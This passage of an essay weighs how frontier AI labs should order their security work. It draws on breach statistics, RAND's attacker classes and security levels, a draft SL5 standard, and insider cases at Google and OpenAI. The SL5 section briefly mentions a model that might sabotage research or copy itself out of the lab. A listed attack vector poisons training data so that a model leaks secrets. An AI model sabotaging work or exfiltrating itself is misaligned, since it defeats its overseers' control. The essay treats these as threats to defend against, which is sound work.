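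Some defences only make sense once the basics are in place. Suppose a lab stores its weights on specialised hardware that keeps them encrypted even while the model runs, but dozens of engineers have accounts that can export a readable copy. A thief with one engineer's password wouldn't need to attack the hardware, however good it is. Mandiant (2026) makes a similar point about attackers who use AI, whose advanced tactics "still rely on exploiting fundamental security gaps to succeed".

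The argument for fixing ordinary failures first works against advanced defences that depend on good basic security, but less well against those designed to limit the damage when basic security fails. For example, if a lab isolates its weight store so that no employee account can export the file, a stolen password gets the thief much less.

### From a principle to an order of work

Baseline lists are meant to turn the advice to "do the basics" into a plan. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, publishes one called the CIS Controls. It contains 18 groups of measures, and the Center sorts the individual measures into three tiers, starting with those it thinks every organisation should have.

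Verizon matches its breach patterns to these controls. Under three of the patterns, which cover complex intrusions, tricks played on staff and simple attacks on web applications, the same account measures come up each time:

- keep an inventory of accounts and disable the dormant ones
- have a set process for granting and withdrawing access
- require multi-factor authentication for remote access and for applications that outsiders can reach

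Those three patterns make up roughly 88% of the breaches. A company that has to start somewhere could reasonably start with this short list.

This doesn't mean the list would have prevented 88% of breaches, because Verizon studied breached organisations without comparing them to similar ones that had the controls and avoided a breach. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security, presents the findings as support for the Center's controls. The Center has contributed to Verizon's report for 13 years, so its endorsement is not quite independent.

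Australia's Essential Eight is a shorter list of measures: patching applications, patching operating systems, using multi-factor authentication, restricting administrator privileges, allowing only approved programs to run, restricting macros in Microsoft Office, hardening applications such as web browsers, and keeping regular backups. In the 2023 version, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for the list, set maturity levels based on how capable an attacker an organisation wants to withstand. It advised reaching the same level on all eight measures before moving up on any of them. This advice applies the open-door argument, since excellent patching does little for a company whose administrators log in with only a password. The Directorate also warned that even the top level won't stop an attacker with enough time, money and determination.

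A lab would need to adapt either list. It might first find every account that can reach the code repository or the weight store, including those of contractors and coding agents, and close the unused ones. Then it could add second login checks, patch internet-facing machines, and trim permissions team by team. Backups are important against ransomware but don't stop someone from copying weights. The lab would have to use its own threat model to set limits on outgoing data and controls on test sandboxes.

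Fixing ordinary failures first is hard advice to apply, because organisations never finish fixing them. In 2025, the median time to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the vulnerable copies were still unpatched, a share that barely changed over several years of effort. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions that Verizon tracked in suppliers' cloud systems took almost eight months.

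The case for fixing ordinary failures first is easier to defend if it means that a lab's next dollar or engineer should go to ordinary gaps for as long as fixing them reduces risk the most. A lab that waited until every ordinary gap was closed would never start on anything else. A lab also has to choose which gaps to fix first. Verizon suggests favouring flaws that attackers have used recently, because in its model the chance of renewed exploitation falls by about half after 30 days without activity, by half again at 90 days, and once more at around nine months. This rule is useful for a team that has too few people to apply every patch promptly, though Verizon notes that AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws could make it less reliable.

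### A company that states single out

The main objection is that averages across all kinds of companies are weak evidence about how attackers would get into a company that foreign intelligence services have targeted. State-affiliated attackers appear in close to 15% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so the averages mostly reflect criminal attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary routes account for 90% of criminal break-ins but only 40% of those by states. In a sample where states are behind 15% of the breaches, ordinary routes account for 82.5% overall. At a company where states are behind 80%, the figure is 50%. The 82.5% figure alone doesn't show that states mostly got in by other routes.

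Like ATT&CK, the samples also omit operations that nobody detected, and Verizon acknowledges that it is less likely to learn of classified breaches. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time to detection was 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases, and these figures exclude intruders who were never detected. Breach counts also treat the theft of a customer list and the theft of model weights equally. A lab might reasonably prioritise blocking a rare route to its weights over a common route to something whose loss would do little harm.

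Attackers can also switch routes, as they did in the attack tree. A state that logs in with a stolen password may also have a zero-day that it didn't use, and breach records would show only the stolen password.

People who put ordinary failures first reply that attackers still mostly use ordinary routes into companies targeted by states, and that forcing a state to use its zero-day has some value anyway. A zero-day costs money to find or buy, and each use risks exposing it. Verizon's figures offer the reply some support. Espionage was the motive in 23% of the simple attacks on web applications, which Verizon likens to finding that someone "left the door open", compared with 12% of the more complex intrusions. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups also exploited the SAP flaw after the patch.

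Spies do use easy routes when they find them, but these figures can't show that they rely on them most of the time, or that they give up when the easy routes close. Neither sample separates out companies that would attract a state as much as a frontier lab does. A proper test of the reply would look at how intruders got into AI labs, and at what capable states did when they targeted a company with basic security in place.

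## The case for preparing for state attackers now

Some people think a lab should start building defences against states before it has proof of a state attack. They give three reasons. Model weights may become a national-security asset, as weapon designs are. Theft can't be undone, because a lab can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password. And the strongest defences take years to build, so a lab that waits for proof will start too late.

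The case for preparing now rests mainly on how long defences take to build. Suppose a defence takes five years to build, and a lab would get one year's warning that a state had made its weights a priority. If the lab waits for the warning before it starts building, it will be exposed for four years. It may get no warning at all, since intelligence services try hard not to give one. The argument can hold even if no state is attacking labs today and stolen passwords and unpatched servers cause nearly every breach.

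### How the argument developed

Ladish and Heim made an early version of this case in a 2022 forum post, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. At the time, Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim researched AI governance. They predicted that states would increasingly target the developers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A state might want military advantages or commercial secrets, or fear that a rival would build AGI first. Ladish and Heim pointed out that a state acts on its beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. Precedents included a Chinese hacking campaign that targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.

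Ladish and Heim also thought AI systems were unusually hard to defend. The paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, had 31 authors, and every developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The Linux kernel, just one part of the software these systems run on, has more than 20 million lines of code. On timing, they said only that security isn't easy to "tack on later". They still recommended up-to-date devices and strong multi-factor authentication as a first step. Teenagers may have carried out two of the attacks they describe, on Twitter and on the chip designer NVIDIA.

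Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument much more urgently, first inside OpenAI and then in public. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he sent the memo to board members after a major security incident and received a formal warning for it. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. Woo and Palazzolo, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information. He denies sharing anything sensitive, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. The reason for his firing doesn't settle whether he was right about security.

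In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that labs had to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately because they were already inventing the algorithms behind AGI. He thought protecting weights mattered less for the moment, because GPT-4 alone would not help a thief much. But he also thought that AGI might be three or four years away and that securing weights probably needed "many years of lead times", so labs had to start that work now too.

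He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research. A country that stole one could immediately run copies of it as researchers and catch up, even from far behind. The developer would lose its lead and the time it had hoped to spend making such systems safe. If a lab reached this capability before its defences were ready, it could either press ahead and expect the weights to be stolen, or pause to finish the defences and risk losing its lead.

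Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders still can't easily check the prediction, because copying an idea leaves the original in place. He has money at stake too, since he turned the essay into an investment thesis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). He gave little evidence for the lead time and referred readers to RAND's study of model weights.

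### RAND's five classes of attacker

For that study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two insider-threat specialists.

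The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Most have a documented use in the real world. The list also includes some AI-specific attacks that most experts thought likely to emerge, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw or a zero-day
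- compromising credentials, for example by tricking staff
- undermining the access control system itself, for example through a flaw in its encryption
- bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
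- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired

Nevo and colleagues defined five classes of operational capacity to show who could use these vectors. Each class describes an operation rather than an attacker, so the same state may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Class | Roughly equal to | Time and maximum budget | Examples |
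|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with some infrastructure | Several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months, $1 million | Large criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
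| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, with state resources such as legal cover | A year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The experts helped score each vector for each class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The final scores are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

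Each score refers to one operation against an average technology company with only widely available security. If a vector involves overcoming a particular defence, the researchers assumed that the company has that defence. Success means getting closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which may explain why even OC5 gets only a 2 for a military takeover. Here are some of the scores, with totals for all 38 vectors.

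| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an isolated network digitally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
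| **Number of vectors scoring above 1** | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| **Number of vectors scoring 5** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

The largest increase in usable vectors, from 15 to 29, is between lone professionals and OC3, neither of which is a state. States can use another nine (the study's text gives eight, but its table shows nine). Seven of the nine involve buildings, hardware or people, which fits the claim that defences against states take a long time to put in place. A lab can change a password policy in a week, but changing a data centre or a chip takes longer. The main advantage of an OC5 operation over OC4 is a better chance of success with vectors that both can use.

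Nevo and colleagues treat a score of 1 as infeasible, but doing so is risky for a lab that expects repeated attacks. If one operation has a 10% chance of succeeding by some route, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they would spread these over many targets.

The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most to the case for preparing now. The experts also differed widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, but relatively little on digital break-ins. Nevo and colleagues suspect that the scores underestimate the threat. Many of the national-security experts told them that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is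 plausible, but only people with access to the same secrets can check it.

### The security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that could withstand the class of operation with the same number. RAND words the higher levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

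The researchers assigned each measure to a level by finding the lowest attacker class that scored above 1 on the attack vector the measure guards against. For example, side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as the faint signals equipment gives off, score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Simple protection against these attacks first appears at SL4, and more advanced protection at SL5. The researchers then adjusted the levels through several rounds of consultation, so the scores don't fully determine them. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

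| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Regular updates, multi-factor authentication, least privilege, commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers; monitoring of copies; hardware security keys for sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access to weights; interfaces that make copying harder; an insider threat programme; elite teams that simulate attacks; two independent layers of security |
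| SL4 | Hardware limits on the output rate; encryption of weights even while in use; a ban on unauthorised devices; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone; software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources; eight independent layers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted this framework to algorithmic insights, and some AI companies have used the levels to frame their own commitments.

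Nevo and colleagues generally advise a lab to get one security level working well before it invests in the next, which seems to favour fixing ordinary failures first. They make an exception for a lab that has to move up several security levels within a few years. They advise such a lab to identify the higher-level measures that take longest and start on them while it works on the lower levels. This recommendation is narrower than putting all defences against states first, and easier to justify.

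In 2024, the researchers considered SL5 impossible to achieve. They thought a lab would probably need help from the national-security community, and that the critical measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, a figure they gave as an example and did not calculate. Experts also disagreed about how much security the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens.

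### A standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies in much more detail what a lab would have to build. It is a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and brings together engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only the requirements with long lead times.

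The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. Even a lab that had started five years of work when RAND's study came out in 2024 might not have finished until 2029, a year late. The draft covers weights, research and software. It also covers data going into and out of the models, because an attacker could poison the inputs or train an imitation on the outputs. It treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider.

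A lab would train its most sensitive models and run them for internal use on an air-gapped network, with no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the systems that handle weights would sit in more isolated zones called weight enclaves. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites.

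The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. They are shielded against stray signals, and their entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Applicants for any clearance fill in a private version of the American government's background form. The lab rescreens them every 13 to 18 months, depending on their clearance level.

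Chips probably have the least flexible timetable. The standard requires AI chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them, with encryption between chips and protection against physical tampering. Current products fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attack. Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so a lab can't simply order them once it feels threatened. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly says that moving supply chains to the United States would take years.

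Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that meeting these requirements would be enough. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also require labs to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, though they accept that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated adversary's attacks. Several people from AI labs, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, helped with the draft, but being listed in the acknowledgements doesn't mean they endorse it.

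Preparing for state attackers need not displace basic security, because the people who design buildings, negotiate with chip makers or run background checks are mostly not the people who patch servers. The two efforts do compete for money and executives' attention, though, and a lab may build an expensive facility for a threat that never comes.

### Keeping out a determined state

Sceptics doubt that any lab could, for years, protect a file it uses every day from a state's top-priority operation. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post noted that even the NSA and CIA have not fully managed to detect and prevent moles. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme on security, China would probably get the weights if they were its first priority. He concludes that labs need the government, which can vet people more thoroughly and threaten leakers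 with prison.

A reply under the same post calls it an "untested hypothesis" that enough resources could secure such a system, and suggests testing it. Trying is worthwhile even if the sceptics are right about OC5. By RAND's definition, states run only a handful of OC5 operations and far more at OC4, so a lab that could stop most OC4 operations would be much safer, even if it remained vulnerable to OC5. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* likewise argues that the level of security matters even when it cannot stop top cyber operations.

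Delaying a theft also helps, because models go out of date. To make stealing a two-terabyte model take two years, a lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 5,000 words of plain text per second. That might be enough for an internal research team, especially if the lab removes the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. It would be far too little for a popular chatbot. A thief who could compress the model to a quarter of its size would need only six months.

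The standard deals with this by keeping the most sensitive models on a network with no internet connection, so a lab couldn't sell online access to them from that network. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to earn more of their value from internal research than from customers. If that expectation is wrong, a company would have to give up a lot of revenue for security, and I doubt many would do so unless their competitors did too.

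### The cost in speed

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would also slow safety research "a lot", along with capabilities research. If the most careful lab slows down, a less careful rival could overtake it, in which case the extra security would have made the world less safe.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown from tighter security may hurt one lab against its American competitors, but that the country is better off with 90% of its speed and its secrets safe than with full speed and everything stolen. He also expects the government to force a security crackdown eventually, which would delay labs more if they had to start from nothing. Because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind, his argument supports security rules for all labs more than it supports one lab going first.

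His comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. Suppose instead that a lab is 12 months ahead of a less careful rival and that a theft would erase its lead. If security slows the lab to 90% speed for two years, its lead shrinks by 2.4 months to 9.6. For security to increase the lab's expected lead, it has to raise the chance of avoiding theft by more than a quarter, for example from 50% to above 62.5%. At 70% speed, the lead shrinks to 4.8 months, and the chance has to become more than 2.5 times as high, which is impossible if it was already 40% or higher.

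The case for preparing now therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, and there is no agreed estimate. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. The risk of theft is uncertain too. Another commenter on Ladish and Heim's post thought that very little AI capabilities research spreads through espionage. Aschenbrenner's essay suggests a reason this could change. Leading labs used to publish most of their methods but have largely stopped, so rivals have more reason to steal them.

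A lab could avoid some of this burden by preparing early and delaying the heavy restrictions. It can negotiate with chip makers and build a secure facility while its researchers work as before, then impose the restrictions only when they move in. The six-month target in the SL5 standard relies on this separation, although staff who have never worked under such rules may need longer to get used to them.

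### One scale for different attackers

RAND's classes combine money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale, and each class by definition has all the capacities of the one below. Real attackers don't fit this scale neatly, and an insider in particular may have plenty of access without knowing how to find a zero-day.

The scores hide this difference further, because each reflects the member of the class that is best at that attack. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker with a crime syndicate's hackers and an employee's access. Nevo and colleagues accept that the scale is a simplification, intended to give companies and policymakers a common language. They advise readers to adjust their defences where the attackers they expect differ from the class.

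That works reasonably well for describing how secure a lab is, but less well for deciding what the lab should do next. RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though the researchers consider them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. A lab that works through the levels strictly in order won't start an insider threat programme until SL3.

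## The case for putting insiders first

People who would put insiders first think RAND's third security level is too late for a lab to start an insider threat programme. They argue that most of what a lab loses passes through someone who had access to it. An engineer might talk too freely over dinner, paste an access key into the wrong channel, or sell a training recipe. Because insiders can only give away what they can access, a threat model should map who can see what before choosing which attackers to consider.

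Starting with insiders is practical because a lab can map who has access to what from its own records, while it can only guess how many zero-days a foreign intelligence service holds. The map also helps against outsiders, since an intruder with a stolen password can see whatever the password's owner can see.

Restricting access to an idea can make a leak much less likely. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 300 technical staff, and each has a 1% chance of leaking an important idea they know, whether through carelessness, for money or under pressure. If all 300 can read about the idea, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If only the 30 people who work on it can, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Restricting access would help less against a recruiter, who would target those 30 from the start.

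The case for putting insiders first is distinctive because it focuses on people who misuse access they are supposed to have, which patches and passwords do not prevent. It loses its point if "insider" also includes every employee whom an outsider tricks, because multi-factor authentication already prevents much of that.

### Ideas that leave in conversation

Most of the expert evidence for this view comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten participants attended in person while ten others contributed separately. They also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged each route feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many participants thought a route could work, not that it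 is likely to succeed.

The researchers list 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six, five of which need little or no hacking:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards secrets
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder

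The other addition is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights.

These routes matter because an idea can be so small. The workshop's notes on what counts as an insight include ideas that somebody could explain in a 30-minute call and knowledge of which approaches don't work. A photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to capture one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who recovered speech from silent video of a vibrating bag of crisps. Elicitation needs no equipment, and it suits a field in which people enjoy explaining their work at conferences. A researcher may not know which details are secret, and a former employee may not realise that what she remembers is proprietary.

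Participants called human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people, the highest-priority threat. They also rated these attacks highly feasible for every class of attacker, though that rating can't apply equally to all of them. An amateur with $1,000 might get a former employee to talk, but could hardly train a spy and get them hired.

The choice of participants may also have affected the result. Three were specialists in human intelligence, and only one was an AI researcher. Specialists know about attacks that others overlook, but they may overrate the kind they know best.

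### Compartments at each level

The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A lab can choose a different level for each asset, such as four for its weights and two for its insights. Participants strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalisation, dividing information, people and systems so that one breach or one person can expose only part of the whole.

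| Level | What compartmentalisation requires |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing beyond ordinary access management |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and keep lists of who may see it |
| ISL3 | The lab defines each compartment in writing, with a code name, its own confidentiality agreement and training. Software enforces the membership list and monitors what passes between compartments |
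| ISL4 | Each compartment has separate encryption and its own security assessment. Even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another's files |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Moving information between them follows a physical procedure, and each has separate suppliers |

If a state gets a spy hired, ISL4 should limit the spy's access to one area of research. The researchers accept that the spy would still be difficult to find.

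The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The experts also disagreed about measures that would damage productivity and culture. Both those who wanted strong security and those who stressed the expense mostly agreed that it was needed and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were worth it.

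### An engineer who copied files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial, while a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000.

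During this period a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office.

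In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison.

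Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The American government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Legally, then, his case is one of theft by an employee, and people who cite it as proven state espionage are relying on a verdict that no longer stands.

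Ding's case is still good evidence for putting insiders first, because he did not have to break in. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. He was convicted anyway, but if that description was accurate, many other people could have taken the same files. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google in late 2023, but the copies had been in his personal account for months. Even a careful exit interview would have come too late, whereas a block on uploads to personal accounts might have stopped him in the first week.

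### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025. According to the complaint, cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

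The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that it does not charge him with trade-secret theft or espionage. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, although that article's headline treats him as guilty.

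Prosecutors broadened their claims in a court filing of 23 November, saying that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports the filing and his denial that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

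The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

RAND's researchers listed hidden devices in conference rooms as a way to obtain insights ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, whoever installed it. Restricting access to files doesn't protect what executives say aloud, so a map of who can access which information also has to cover who can enter which rooms. Staff apparently found this device within two days, but if prosecutors are right about the September recordings, someone had already captured weeks of conversation.

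A court filing also alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An assistant that can search everything belongs on the access map, since it may show users material they couldn't open themselves.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The November 2026 Reuters report on OpenAI's security is about access rather than theft. Its five main sources said that some staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo on the subject "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

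Their complaints concerned the shared code repository and the open research documentation. The repository's density may once have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much code. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain critical details of its models, and that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

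The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, so neither account settles how serious the exposure was. The company doesn't deny the main fact, that many employees could read code for projects they didn't work on, but it disputes how much that code would have given away. The report doesn't identify a recruited employee who exploited this access. However, the outside researchers who broke in through employees' accounts in July did reach the shared repository, so broad staff access increased what they could get.

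### Mistakes and betrayal need different controls

Insider controls do two different jobs. They correct careless employees, who want to follow the rules and will usually respond to a warning, and they guard against employees recruited by an attacker, who know the rules and look for a way round them.

| Control | Against a mistake | Against a recruited employee |
|---|---|---|
| Data classification: labels that show how sensitive a file is and where it may go | Strong. The engineer knows what not to share, and software can block the wrong channel | Weak alone. The labels also show what is worth stealing |
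| Access reviews: regular checks on who still needs what | Limit what one slip can expose | Limit the theft to what the job requires |
| Two-person approval for sensitive actions | A colleague may notice the wrong file or recipient | The thief has to deceive or recruit a second person, unless she can memorise the secret |
| Monitoring of files and behaviour | Can catch an accidental upload early | Can catch bulk copying, but not a conversation |
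| Vetting before and during employment | Little use | May reveal debts or hidden interests, but can miss someone recruited later |
| Leaver procedures: closing accounts, recovering devices, reminding people what is secret | Strong against forgotten access and innocent disclosure | Stop further access, but don't retrieve earlier copies |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place training and leaver procedures at ISL2. At ISL3 they add formal classification, screening of new staff and software that looks for unusual behaviour. At ISL4 they add two-person access to the most sensitive insights, rules about reporting relationships, and compulsory holidays, because irregularities may be noticed when the usual person is away. They also suggest "canary traps", in which the lab plants false details and watches for them to appear elsewhere.

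Access reviews do the most for both problems, and they also limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen password. A lab that accepts the case for putting insiders first could start with these reviews without deciding how many of its staff might be spies. Even a perfect review won't stop an engineer from selling a training recipe she needs for her job. Two-person approval doesn't help if she can remember the recipe, and monitoring won't catch her if she describes it over lunch. To prevent this, the lab depends on vetting, colleagues who notice that something is wrong, and her having good reasons to refuse.

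### What the controls do to a research company

Compartments slow research because useful ideas often come from combining work in different areas. RAND's researchers acknowledge that banning people from belonging to two top compartments would be particularly hard in AI for this reason. Only one of their participants was an AI researcher, so they heard little from the people who would have to work this way. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff.

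Restrictions can also make a lab less secure if they drive people away. If tighter rules cause ten senior researchers to resign, the lab has ten more former employees who know valuable ideas, and RAND's experts considered former employees a feasible route for every attacker. A lab would have to weigh that risk against whatever its new compartments protect.

This objection is strong against ISL5, which includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, but weaker against ISL2 or ISL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ISL3 with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Some ISL3 controls are also fairly flexible. With just-in-time access, for example, an engineer gets special privileges when she needs them and loses them afterwards. The short wait is less disruptive than a permanent barrier, which might make her abandon an idea. But if every request takes three days,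 people will start sharing passwords.

Monitoring creates a different problem, because somebody collecting documents for the board can look much like somebody collecting them for a rival. In an invented example, a lab has 2,000 employees, two of whom have been recruited by outsiders, and its software flags 90% of recruited employees and 2% of everyone else. It flags about 42 people, about 40 of them innocent. If the lab treats every alert as an accusation, staff will learn not to look into anything that worries them. The public knows about the warnings at OpenAI only because people talked to a reporter, and a canary trap might have caught those people too.

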